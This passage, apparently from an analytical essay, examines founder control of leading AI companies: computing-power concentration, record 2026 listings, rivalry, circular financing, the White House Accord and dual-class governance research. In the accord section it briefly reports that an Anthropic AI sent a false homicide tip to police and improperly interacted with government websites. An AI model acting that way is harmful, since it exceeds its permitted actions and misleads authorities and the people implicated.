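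The public sector's total computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, by Epoch AI's figures, while that of private companies grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power rises by half every year. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Musk's company xAI (since acquired by SpaceX), with more than 50 times Summit's performance. The largest known public system, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*.

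The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. If there is a bias, it probably makes the private share look too small, since Google says little about where it uses its own chips, whereas public laboratories usually announce their large machines. Missing secret military systems would instead make the public share look too small. Neither possibility is likely to reverse the gap between a private share of 80% and a public share of less than 20%. But the private share includes widely held Microsoft as well as founder-controlled Meta, so it is evidence about companies in general. Public researchers can also rent private machines, so the ownership shares don't show who has access.

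### What does it cost to compete?

Colossus had about $7 billion worth of hardware in March 2025. The cost of leading systems had been growing 1.9-fold a year, and Pilz and colleagues calculated that at that rate, the leading system of June 2030 would cost about $200 billion. They doubted that it could get enough electricity, because it would need the output of nine nuclear reactors. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

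Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Both figures include companies under every kind of control. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

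Two founder-controlled companies, SpaceX and Anthropic, each raised tens of billions of dollars by going public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and the total reached $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Some of that money is for rockets and satellites. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, of which $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock, as NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports. Saudi Aramco's 2019 listing, one of the largest before them, raised $25.6 billion.

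Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to buyers that included several of its suppliers and rivals, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In total, it raised about $105 billion by issuing shares equal to about a tenth of its value, which was $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and other promised shares. Buyers knew that the founders would keep their majority of the general vote and still paid more than the price range Anthropic had first proposed, so founder control did not deter them. We cannot tell from one sale whether they would have paid more for shares with a real say.

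### Revenue and founders' wealth

Revenue lets a company buy computing power without raising more money from investors. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to Khaleej Times. Its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year and assumes that customers keep buying, reached $81 billion at the end of October. Its actual revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and about another $5 billion in the third quarter. A newcomer without customers would have to raise such sums entirely from investors.

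Revenue is a poor basis for ranking the leading AI developers because some of them don't disclose how much of it comes from AI. Anthropic sells little besides its models, but Google and Meta use AI to choose advertisements and improve their other products, and Epoch AI notes that they don't disclose hard numbers for these uses.

Founders' wealth can be either more concentrated than revenue or much less so. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites a Reuters estimate that each of Anthropic's seven founders had a stake worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Together, their stakes were worth about $140 billion on paper. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, which added more than $3 billion to each stake. If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80%, each will have about $4 billion left at the offering price.

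Musk's 42% claim on SpaceX is many times larger than any Anthropic founder's share of Anthropic, so his wealth depends far more on his company's success than theirs does. Some investors hold more of Anthropic than its founders do. Mint puts the stake of ICONIQ Capital, an early backer, at around $30 billion.

### Why can the lead change hands while the cost of entry rises?

The companies that take turns leading in AI capability are mostly the ones that can already pay for the next round of chips. One moves ahead when it finishes a larger or better-trained model, and then a rival that started a few weeks later passes it. The lead can keep changing this way for years without a newcomer joining them.

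Matching last year's best model can get cheaper even in a year when the cost of building a new leading model doubles. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 149.7 on the capabilities index, almost the same as GPT-5 scored on its release eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, although it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Latecomers can use published methods and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. They also avoid some of the leader's failed experiments.

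A good model is also of limited use without the chips to run it at scale. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may get answers as good as those the leading companies sold six months earlier, but only as many as their hardware can produce. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 this took roughly half of its computing power, according to Epoch AI. It used the rest to train models and run experiments. Two organisations with equally capable models can therefore get very different amounts of work from them. As long as people use AI mainly for advice and drafts, the quality of the model matters most, and quality spreads quickly. If AI does more of the work itself, the number of copies an organisation can run will matter more, and that depends on chips.

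### How much of this do founder-controlled companies have?

OpenAI had the top capability score for most of the year to June 2026. It is not founder-controlled, and its board answers to a nonprofit foundation. Founders already controlled its nearest rivals during that period or have since gained control of the general vote at them.

The share of computing power held by founder-controlled companies depends on whether one counts chips owned or chips used. Of the five largest owners, Alphabet and Meta are founder-controlled, while Microsoft and Amazon are not. Oracle is borderline because its co-founder Larry Ellison has owned around 40% of its one-vote shares in recent years. Google has a quarter of the world's computing power, and adding what Meta's and SpaceX's AI laboratories use brings the founder-controlled share to about a third. The real share is probably higher, since Meta also runs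 its advertising systems on AI chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for 52% of the computing power used by the five frontier developers in December 2025. The figure is 72% if one includes Anthropic, whose founders gained their guaranteed majority of the general vote only at the listing.

These percentages show where founder control exists today, but they are not evidence that it caused the concentration. If Page and Brin gave up their extra votes tomorrow, Google would still own a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

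Founder control is more likely to have affected how the companies raised the money. If the founders of SpaceX and Anthropic had had to give up votes for the money, they might have sold fewer shares and built less, or sold as many and accepted weaker control.

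## Do rival AI companies check one another?

People who worry little about founder control usually expect rival companies to check a founder, even one who can replace his whole board. They argue that several companies have models of comparable capability and conflicting interests. If one company abuses its position, the others can take its customers and staff, sue it, criticise it or fund its political opponents. On this view, no company can dominate, whoever controls it.

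Such threats work only when a company expects to lose more from an abuse than it gains. Suppose a company could make $1 billion from an abuse but would lose $4 billion in profit if its rivals noticed and responded. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is above 25%. A price rise is public from the first day, so the chance that rivals notice is close to 100%. If the company secretly uses an unreleased model to its own advantage, the chance may be close to zero. The threats also work only if rivals want to respond and haven't agreed with one another not to.

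### From OpenAI's founding to Altman's warnings

Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before, and the founders meant OpenAI to be a counterweight, so that no single company would control the technology.

Other companies later began as counterweights to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023. In 2024 the field had two leading camps: Google, and OpenAI with its partner Microsoft. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) lists five contenders a year later: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

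Altman repeatedly warned in 2026 about concentrated control of AI. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that concentrating AI in one company or country would be dangerous, according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026). That summer he said on a podcast that control by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", as quoted in News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). In September he wrote that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control, according to Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026).

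Altman has something to gain from this view. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, interpreted a similar warning from Altman in August as a veiled attack on Dario Amodei, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly. People who believe that competition among many companies is the best protection have less reason to support the rules Amodei wants. News Anyway also points out that OpenAI itself keeps its strongest models closed.

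### Customers who leave

In spring 2026, many paying users of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, kept hitting usage limits. Some moved their work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI was promoting with special deals, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). In May, Anthropic rented a large data centre, doubled the five-hour usage limits on its own coding tool and stopped lowering them at peak hours. Customers got these changes without a vote or a regulator, and the same pressure would work on a founder with 80% of the votes.

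Competition also limits prices. OpenAI has launched a cheaper ChatGPT subscription at $8 a month and shows advertisements in the product as another source of income. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Wheatley writes that Chinese open-weight models match the best American ones and cost far less to run. That probably overstates their quality, since they lag by about half a year, but customers who find the leading models too expensive can still do a lot with models as good as the best ones of six months ago.

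Competition gives much less protection to people who are not customers. In April 2026, the families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI for negligence, claiming that it failed to act on warnings from its automated safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Whatever the court decides, the victims could not have protected themselves by switching to a rival such as Claude.

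### Staff who leave

Skilled employees are scarce, and any of the leading companies would hire another's researchers, so they can leave if they want to. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and built a serious competitor to it.

The same freedom to leave can weaken a check inside a company. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days the board agreed to reinstate him. Competition for staff had helped a chief executive overcome the only body that could dismiss him. Employees who can leave have power over their company's leaders, but they may use it to protect a leader they like or the value of their own shares.

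### Lawsuits and public criticism

A rival can sue a company only over a wrong that gives it a legal right to sue. Musk could sue OpenAI because he had helped found and fund it, which few competitors have done. His suit failed because he filed it too late, though his lawyer plans to appeal, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026).

Public criticism costs less than a lawsuit and needs no legal claim. The leaders of these companies know the technology well and have an incentive to find fault with each other, so they can tell the public things that outsiders might miss. But they can stop whenever it suits them. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation. In May, as his company SpaceX began renting Anthropic a data centre, he wrote that he had met its senior leaders and was "impressed". He may have sincerely changed his mind, but either way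 Anthropic lost one of its loudest critics.

Criticism from a rival has sometimes been followed by larger promises. Shortly before its listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Musk urged it to give shares directly to the public instead, then promised every American child a share of SpaceX, a gift worth about $10.5 billion. Altman has suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI. These promises are about wealth, and Musk has given no details of his. Even if he keeps it, a few ordinary shares per family will not threaten his voting majority.

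### Political spending on opposite sides

The AI industry began funding both sides of the American political debate over AI regulation in 2025. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started that August with more than $100 million. It campaigns for lighter regulation and faster development. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then formed Public First Action, which favours transparency rules and opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, though the company later said the money could not pay for election advertising. Amodei added $1 million of his own.

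The two groups opposed each other in the race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, was running for the seat, and Leading the Future had made him its first target. Public First Action spent $13.16 million supporting him, more than half of the $23.33 million it spent on all primaries.

This kind of opposition limits political power in one respect. A group with $100 million can frighten legislators across the country by making an example of one, but the threat is weaker if a legislator who regulates AI can expect help from the other side. To tell whether this worked, one would have to look at both who won the seat and what other legislators then did about AI.

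Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million by February 2026, about half of what Leading the Future started with. More money from both sides also makes the whole industry more important to candidates. Voters who want something that no AI company wants, such as breaking up the largest ones, have no comparable source of money. The advertisements are also often about other issues. Public First Action ran one praising Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety, from which voters could learn little about the AI dispute that motivated the funding.

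These sums are small for the companies, and any of them could spend far more if it thought a law was important enough. Anthropic's $20 million is about 0.02% of the $105 billion it raised around its listing.

### Rivals that own and supply each other

The argument that rival companies check one another is weaker if they also profit from one another. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or both, and much of the money comes back to them as payment for computing power or chips. Critics call this circular financing. The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft below come from Anthropic's listing documents, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

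| Investor | Money put into Anthropic | What Anthropic has committed to pay it | Money put into OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $23 billion, and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets targets | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | None reported |
| Amazon | About $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more on conditions | $110 billion through 2036 | Part of a $122 billion round |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $44.9 billion | Roughly 27% of the company after the 2025 reorganisation |
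| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | Mostly indirect, through suppliers that buy its chips | Part of the same $122 billion round |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft these payments, which total $269.4 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than three years of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2026 rate. OpenAI has similar contracts. In late 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing power from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon.

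Before the listing, Bloomberg put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly 9% and Google's at at least 6.6%, counting all options and promised shares. Amazon also held notes it could convert into about another 11%. Zinner's higher figures for both companies are their stakes after the offering.

These stakes do not let the investors give orders. Amazon has no votes, and NDTV Profit reports that it has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board. But Amazon releases its promised $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a target for computing capacity, which gives it leverage over Anthropic that a shareholder vote could not remove.

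The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of such sales in 2025. They learn Anthropic's prices and terms through these sales while developing competing models. Anthropic told investors that its dependence on a few partners could lead to conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power. If Anthropic accused Google of an abuse, it would be accusing a company that invests in it, supplies it and distributes its models.

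Anthropic's best protection against pressure from a supplier is that it has several, and they compete with one another. Amazon would gain little by pressuring Anthropic if Google then got the business. But Anthropic has made multi-year commitments to each supplier, and it says that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and slow.

### Musk as Anthropic's landlord

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic’s tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers*, called the deal a big win for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, while Musk was fighting OpenAI in court. On this view, the deal helped keep Anthropic strong enough to check OpenAI.

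It also gave Musk power over Anthropic. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that either side can withdraw on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, Musk could take back a large part of a competitor's computing power within about three months.

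That would cost Musk a lot of money. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. If that is still true of the larger deal, Anthropic depends on Musk more than he depends on Anthropic. If it isn't, each can badly hurt the other, so both have a reason to avoid a fight, even if one sees the other do something the public ought to know about.

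### Investors who own every side

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most large investors would in effect own part of the whole AI industry. Such investors may not want the companies to compete hard. Suppose a price cut by Anthropic would raise its own profit by $100 million and lower OpenAI's by $150 million. An investor who owned 10% of Anthropic alone would gain $10 million. An investor who owned 10% of each company would gain $10 million from Anthropic but lose $15 million from OpenAI, and so would prefer that Anthropic not cut its prices.

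Founder control makes it less of a worry that investors with shares in several AI companies will discourage them from competing. Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX, so fund managers who hold shares in all its competitors cannot make him go easy on them. Anthropic's founders are in a similar position in the general vote. At Microsoft, where fund managers are the largest shareholders, diversified investors could in principle push for less competition. This is an inference from incentives, and Microsoft has competed hard so far, but it is one way founders' votes could make rivalry stronger.

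Circular financing also gives rivals an interest in one another's survival. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Microsoft and Amazon would lose both an investment and a large customer. Losses on that scale could spread to people who own no AI shares, a risk that the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) discusses. A government might then feel obliged to step in, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from its competitors. In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, though she later retreated from the remark.

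### When rivalry loosens restraint

A company that slows down to make its models safer loses ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic had long pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

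Such a lead is rare, since a new model tops Epoch AI's index every couple of months, often by a tiny margin. Anthropic may have a larger lead with unreleased models, but on the public evidence its new condition for pausing would seldom apply. Close competition keeps any one company from dominating, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to weaken a promise to the public.

Pausing was sometimes possible despite competition. Anthropic's listing documents disclosed a month-long pause in AI training, but that pause was voluntary and followed security failures. Defenders of the new policy can also point out that a pause by one careful company might do little good if less careful companies carried on.

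Amodei drew a broader conclusion in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026). He wrote that he had come to think companies needed both to invest in preventing risks and to give safety work time to keep up by "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*). He estimated that a coordinated limit could give companies one or two more years before AI systems reached critical levels of capability, according to the Greek news report *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (enikos.gr, 2026).

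His proposal makes sense if every company would rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. Acting in its own interest, each company then races, and all of them end up with a result they like less than slowing down together. More competitors would make this worse, because each extra company might refuse to slow down. Musk and Altman both backed the essay's main point within two days, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

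Agreements between competitors can also be dangerous because they reduce competition. If the leading companies agree to delay better models, they may make the world safer, but they also spare themselves the expense of outdoing each other. American antitrust law treats many such agreements as illegal. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) says that even sharing safety research directly could break the law, and proposes that companies share it through a third party. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting to reassure the public. That may be right for safety audits, which each company can arrange alone, but a joint limit on the pace of development is harder to reconcile with the law.

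### Does the White House Accord check the companies or unite them?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

An agreement like this checks its members if they can detect violations and do something about them. External auditors may help detect violations, though it matters who chooses and pays them. A signatory that catches another cheating can complain publicly, but it could do that before the agreement. VandeHei and Allen think the companies may eventually regulate each other. As competitors, they would have the knowledge and motive to catch one another's lapses, but they could also write standards that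 suit the six of them and that a smaller newcomer could not afford to meet.

Ball had proposed a different kind of private regulation, in which several private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would get protection from some lawsuits over their users' misconduct. The certifiers would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. Ball relies on rivalry among the regulators, which the government can police, whereas the accord leaves much more to the companies themselves.

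The first serious test of the new arrangement came within weeks, when Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. The White House then said that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional" for companies. The correction came from the government, acting on Anthropic's own disclosure, and rival companies played no reported part in it.

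So far the accord has done more to unite the companies' political power than to check it. It gives six competitors a common alternative to legislation. Trump can point to it as well, and he has no interest in new regulation, according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei has called for stronger regulation and Altman says he would welcome federal safety requirements, so the companies are not united against all laws. There is also no sign that they have stopped competing for customers. But the companies are one of the few groups with the knowledge and money to oppose a weak set of rules, and they have now agreed to one.

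Most large AI companies also took the same side in the debate over open-weight models. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict these models, and Google signed soon afterwards. According to News Anyway, Anthropic was the only major frontier company that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it. Legislators who wanted a different view from within the industry therefore had only one large company to consult.

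### Which kinds of power does rivalry limit?

Rivalry is best at limiting market power, because customers notice high prices and poor service and can switch to one of several good alternatives. It is a weaker limit further up the supply chain. A customer can leave Anthropic for OpenAI in an afternoon, but both companies buy computing power from Microsoft and Amazon. Even if rivalry keeps any single company from dominating, it may not limit what a handful of companies can do together.

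AI companies limit one another's political power when they disagree, but their number makes them stronger when they want the same thing. Legislators who want safety rules can now find money and expertise on their side, which they could not count on when Leading the Future started.

Rivalry also limits part of the power that comes from controlling an AI system. A company will lose some users to rivals if its public model refuses reasonable requests or lectures them on the founder's opinions. Rivals have much less effect on how a company uses its models internally, because they usually cannot see that use and it involves no customers who could leave.

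Competition does little to weaken a controlling founder's power over his own company. It can shrink the company or even bankrupt it, but it cannot replace him while the company survives. If Meta's AI fails, Zuckerberg will still control Meta, though it will be worth less. Microsoft's chief executive could lose his job over the same failure.

The benefits of rivalry do not depend on having founders in charge. OpenAI competes as hard as the others under its nonprofit foundation, and so does Microsoft under ordinary shareholders. These benefits are a reason to keep several organisations in the field, and a strong reason not to merge them all into one public agency, but they do not favour founders over other people who might run those organisations.

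## Does a founder's voting control entrench private power?

Critics of founder control argue that nobody, including rivals, can remove a founder with voting control, so he stays in charge even if he fails. If he owns only part of the company, other people bear much of the loss from his mistakes. He can also use the company for his own ends, and the public has no vote to stop him. Critics conclude that founder control entrenches private power, which lasts longer and meets less resistance than it would in a widely held company.

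Economists and lawyers have long studied how founders treat shareholders at dual-class companies, where some shares carry more votes than others. They know much less about how founder control affects people who aren't shareholders.

### How a small stake changes a founder's incentives

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) considers a hypothetical controlling shareholder who could personally gain $100 million from a decision that lowers the company's value. If he owns 25% of the shares, he bears a quarter of the loss, so he comes out ahead as long as the company loses less than $400 million. If he owns 5%, he comes out ahead as long as it loses less than $2 billion. In general, a controller who owns a fraction *a* of the equity gains from a decision that brings him *B* if the company loses less than *B*/*a*.

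The loss a founder will accept grows faster as his stake shrinks. Reducing his stake from 30% to 25% raises that loss from about $333 million to $400 million, while reducing it from 10% to 5% raises the loss from $1 billion to $2 billion.

On the same assumptions, Musk, with 42% of SpaceX, would accept a loss to the company of up to about $240 million for a private gain of $100 million. Zuckerberg, with 13% of Meta, would accept a loss of up to about $770 million. Anthropic's seven founders together would accept up to about $1 billion now and $5 billion once they have given away 80% of their shares. Giving away the shares would weaken their financial reason to avoid waste, though less so if charities they care about still hold them.

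Even a controller with a modest stake can lose a lot of money from a big mistake. Davis puts SpaceX's value at $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 1% fall would have cost Musk nearly $9 billion, which is more than most private whims are worth.

Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about controllers who own a small share of a company but can't be dismissed. Managers of widely held companies often own even less, but shareholders can dismiss them. An owner with 60% of the shares is also safe from dismissal, but bears most of any loss.

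The private gain can be something other than money. Their examples include staying on as chief executive when someone better is available, buying companies to gain stature, and refusing a good takeover offer. They also count strategies that move the world in a direction the controller favours. A founder who sacrifices profit to make AI safer would fit that description, and so would one who does it to spread his political opinions.

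### Why investors might agree to founder control

Investors buy these shares willingly, and they may have good reasons. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that a founder wants control to protect a plan that he believes will earn more than the market return, though he cannot prove this to anyone else. When early results disappoint, investors cannot tell whether the plan is bad, the founder is lazy or he has been unlucky, so they might shut down a project that would have succeeded. If they let him keep control, they risk his being wrong or dishonest, but they get their proportionate share of the profits if he is right.

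Henry Ford's first car company closed because its investors wanted to start selling cars immediately and he wanted to perfect the design. Investors in his second company replaced him after a similar dispute. He insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the most successful companies in history.

The story is weaker evidence than it seems because the investors in the second company did well without Ford. They renamed it Cadillac and produced the car he had designed. Founders who kept control and failed are also less likely to become examples than a famous success like Ford. Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects founders who are right will also protect those who are mistaken.

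Goshen and Hamdani are wary of dual-class shares. They see more balance when a founder keeps control by owning a large part of the company, and they want close scrutiny of attempts to separate votes from ownership. Their defence therefore fits Musk, with his 42%, better than it fits Zuckerberg or the founders of Anthropic.

### What happened to company value

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, was higher when insiders owned more of the equity and lower when they held more of the votes.

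This pattern could arise even if founder control harms no one, for example if founders of weaker companies are more reluctant to give up their votes. To isolate the effect of ownership, Gompers and colleagues used traits that might predict supervoting shares without directly affecting a company's value, such as whether the company is named after a person. The effect of votes then almost disappeared, while the effect of equity mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt this method because a person's name on a company often indicates a founding family, which may affect its value in other ways. Still, the equity result fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's arithmetic and suggests that a controller's small stake is a bigger problem than his many votes.

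Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie examined how the money might be lost, studying 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 and again comparing insiders' votes with their equity. Adams and Ferreira report that at companies with a higher ratio of votes to equity, a dollar of the company's cash was worth less to outside shareholders and the chief executive earned more. The stock market also reacted worse to these companies' acquisitions, and their large capital investments added less to shareholders' wealth. The result on capital investment is the most relevant to companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But the researchers did not try to show causation, and a high ratio could reflect many votes or little equity.

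Investors who buy shares in a company whose insiders hold supervoting stock do not necessarily get a bad deal. Scott Smart and two co-authors followed 2,622 companies that listed in the 1990s, 253 of them dual-class. Shares in the dual-class companies sold for less relative to earnings, but investors who bought at the lower price did not earn unusually poor returns. The insiders had in effect paid for their control by accepting less for the shares they sold. When 37 of these companies later gave every share equal votes, their shares outperformed by 5% to 6% around the change, so investors thought insider control had still been lowering the shares' value.

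These older samples are also an uncertain guide to AI companies, because the dual-class companies of the 1990s were mainly family firms and media companies, while the recent wave has been founder-led technology firms.

### Founders who stay too long

How long a founder keeps special voting rights may matter more than the rights themselves. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) describes the media company Viacom, which Sumner Redstone controlled from the late 1980s. Investors had reason to be happy with him in the 1990s. In 2016, when Redstone was 93, Viacom's former chief executive and a long-serving director sued, alleging that he could no longer stand, read or speak coherently. Outside investors owned about 90% of the equity but could do nothing. The two sides settled, and Redstone kept control.

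Founders grow old and industries change, so the advantages of having a particular founder in charge tend to fade. Many founders also sell shares while keeping their votes, which weakens their incentives. Snap's two founders each owned about 18% of the company when it listed in 2017, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that they could each sell down to 1.4% without losing control.

A founder may have little reason to give up his extra voting rights, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. If giving every share an equal vote would add $1 billion to the company's value, a founder who owns 5% of it would gain $50 million. He will refuse if control is worth more than that to him.

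Company valuations broadly follow the pattern that Bebchuk and Kastiel predicted. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched American dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar companies that had equal votes. At the end of the year they listed, the average Tobin's Q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. Companies still managed by a founder under 49 accounted for the premium.

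The dual-class companies' valuation premium turned into a discount of about 0.2 points of Tobin's Q roughly seven years after listing. The discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies adopted equal votes within a decade. Cremers and colleagues warn that founders of fashionable companies may be better able to demand special votes. If so, valuations would fall when the fashion passed, even if the votes did no harm.

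Bebchuk and Kastiel want extra voting rights to expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller agree to extend them. Cremers and colleagues' results support holding the first vote after seven years. Google listed in 2004, so under a fifteen-year limit Page and Brin would have faced a vote in 2019. Meta, then Facebook, listed in 2012, so Zuckerberg would face one in 2027. Even with a seven-year limit, Musk would not face one at SpaceX until 2033. By then the cost of a leading computing cluster would have risen about ninetyfold if it kept growing at its recent rate.

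A time limit would determine how long the founder keeps voting control, but that control would then pass to the other shareholders, and the public would still have no vote.

### Can failure remove a founder?

According to the prospectus that Davis quotes, SpaceX's charter lets only the holders of supervoting shares remove Musk. He holds most of those shares, so on paper he cannot be removed without his consent, however badly he performs.

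Chief executives of dual-class companies do not seem to last much longer than others. Adams and Ferreira collected data on 3,290 American listings from 2000 to 2025. Founders who were chief executive at the listing and later left the post stayed an average of 5.16 years after listing at dual-class companies and 5.39 years at the rest. But dual-class listings are more recent, so many of the longest stays there may not have ended yet. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of founders at dual-class companies had kept the job, compared with 67% elsewhere. The difference is modest, and the comparison leaves out companies that collapsed or were sold.

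Evidence is mixed on whether these executives lose their jobs when results are poor. Smart and his co-authors found that the link between bad performance and a change of chief executive was weaker at dual-class companies. Adams and Ferreira report that Aran, Brian Broughman and Pollman found the opposite in a 2025 study of venture-backed companies.

Lenders and investors can push out a founder even when they lack the votes to remove him. Aran and Pollman give the example of John Foley of Peloton, the exercise-bike company, who held nearly 40% of the votes, while two co-founders held another 18%. Foley had borrowed against about a fifth of his Peloton shares, which then lost nine-tenths of their value, and Goldman Sachs repeatedly asked him for more collateral. Meanwhile, an activist fund campaigned for him to go. He resigned as chief executive in February 2022, though he denied that the loans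 were the main reason. Travis Kalanick resigned from Uber in 2017 after a series of scandals, even though the investors pressing him to leave had only 40% of the votes.

These founders left because their companies were in financial or legal trouble. A founder whose company makes money in ways that harm other people may never face the same pressure to leave. Some founders also keep their influence after resigning. Matthew Salzberg resigned as chief executive of Blue Apron, a meal-kit company, in 2017, but he became executive chairman and kept his voting control.

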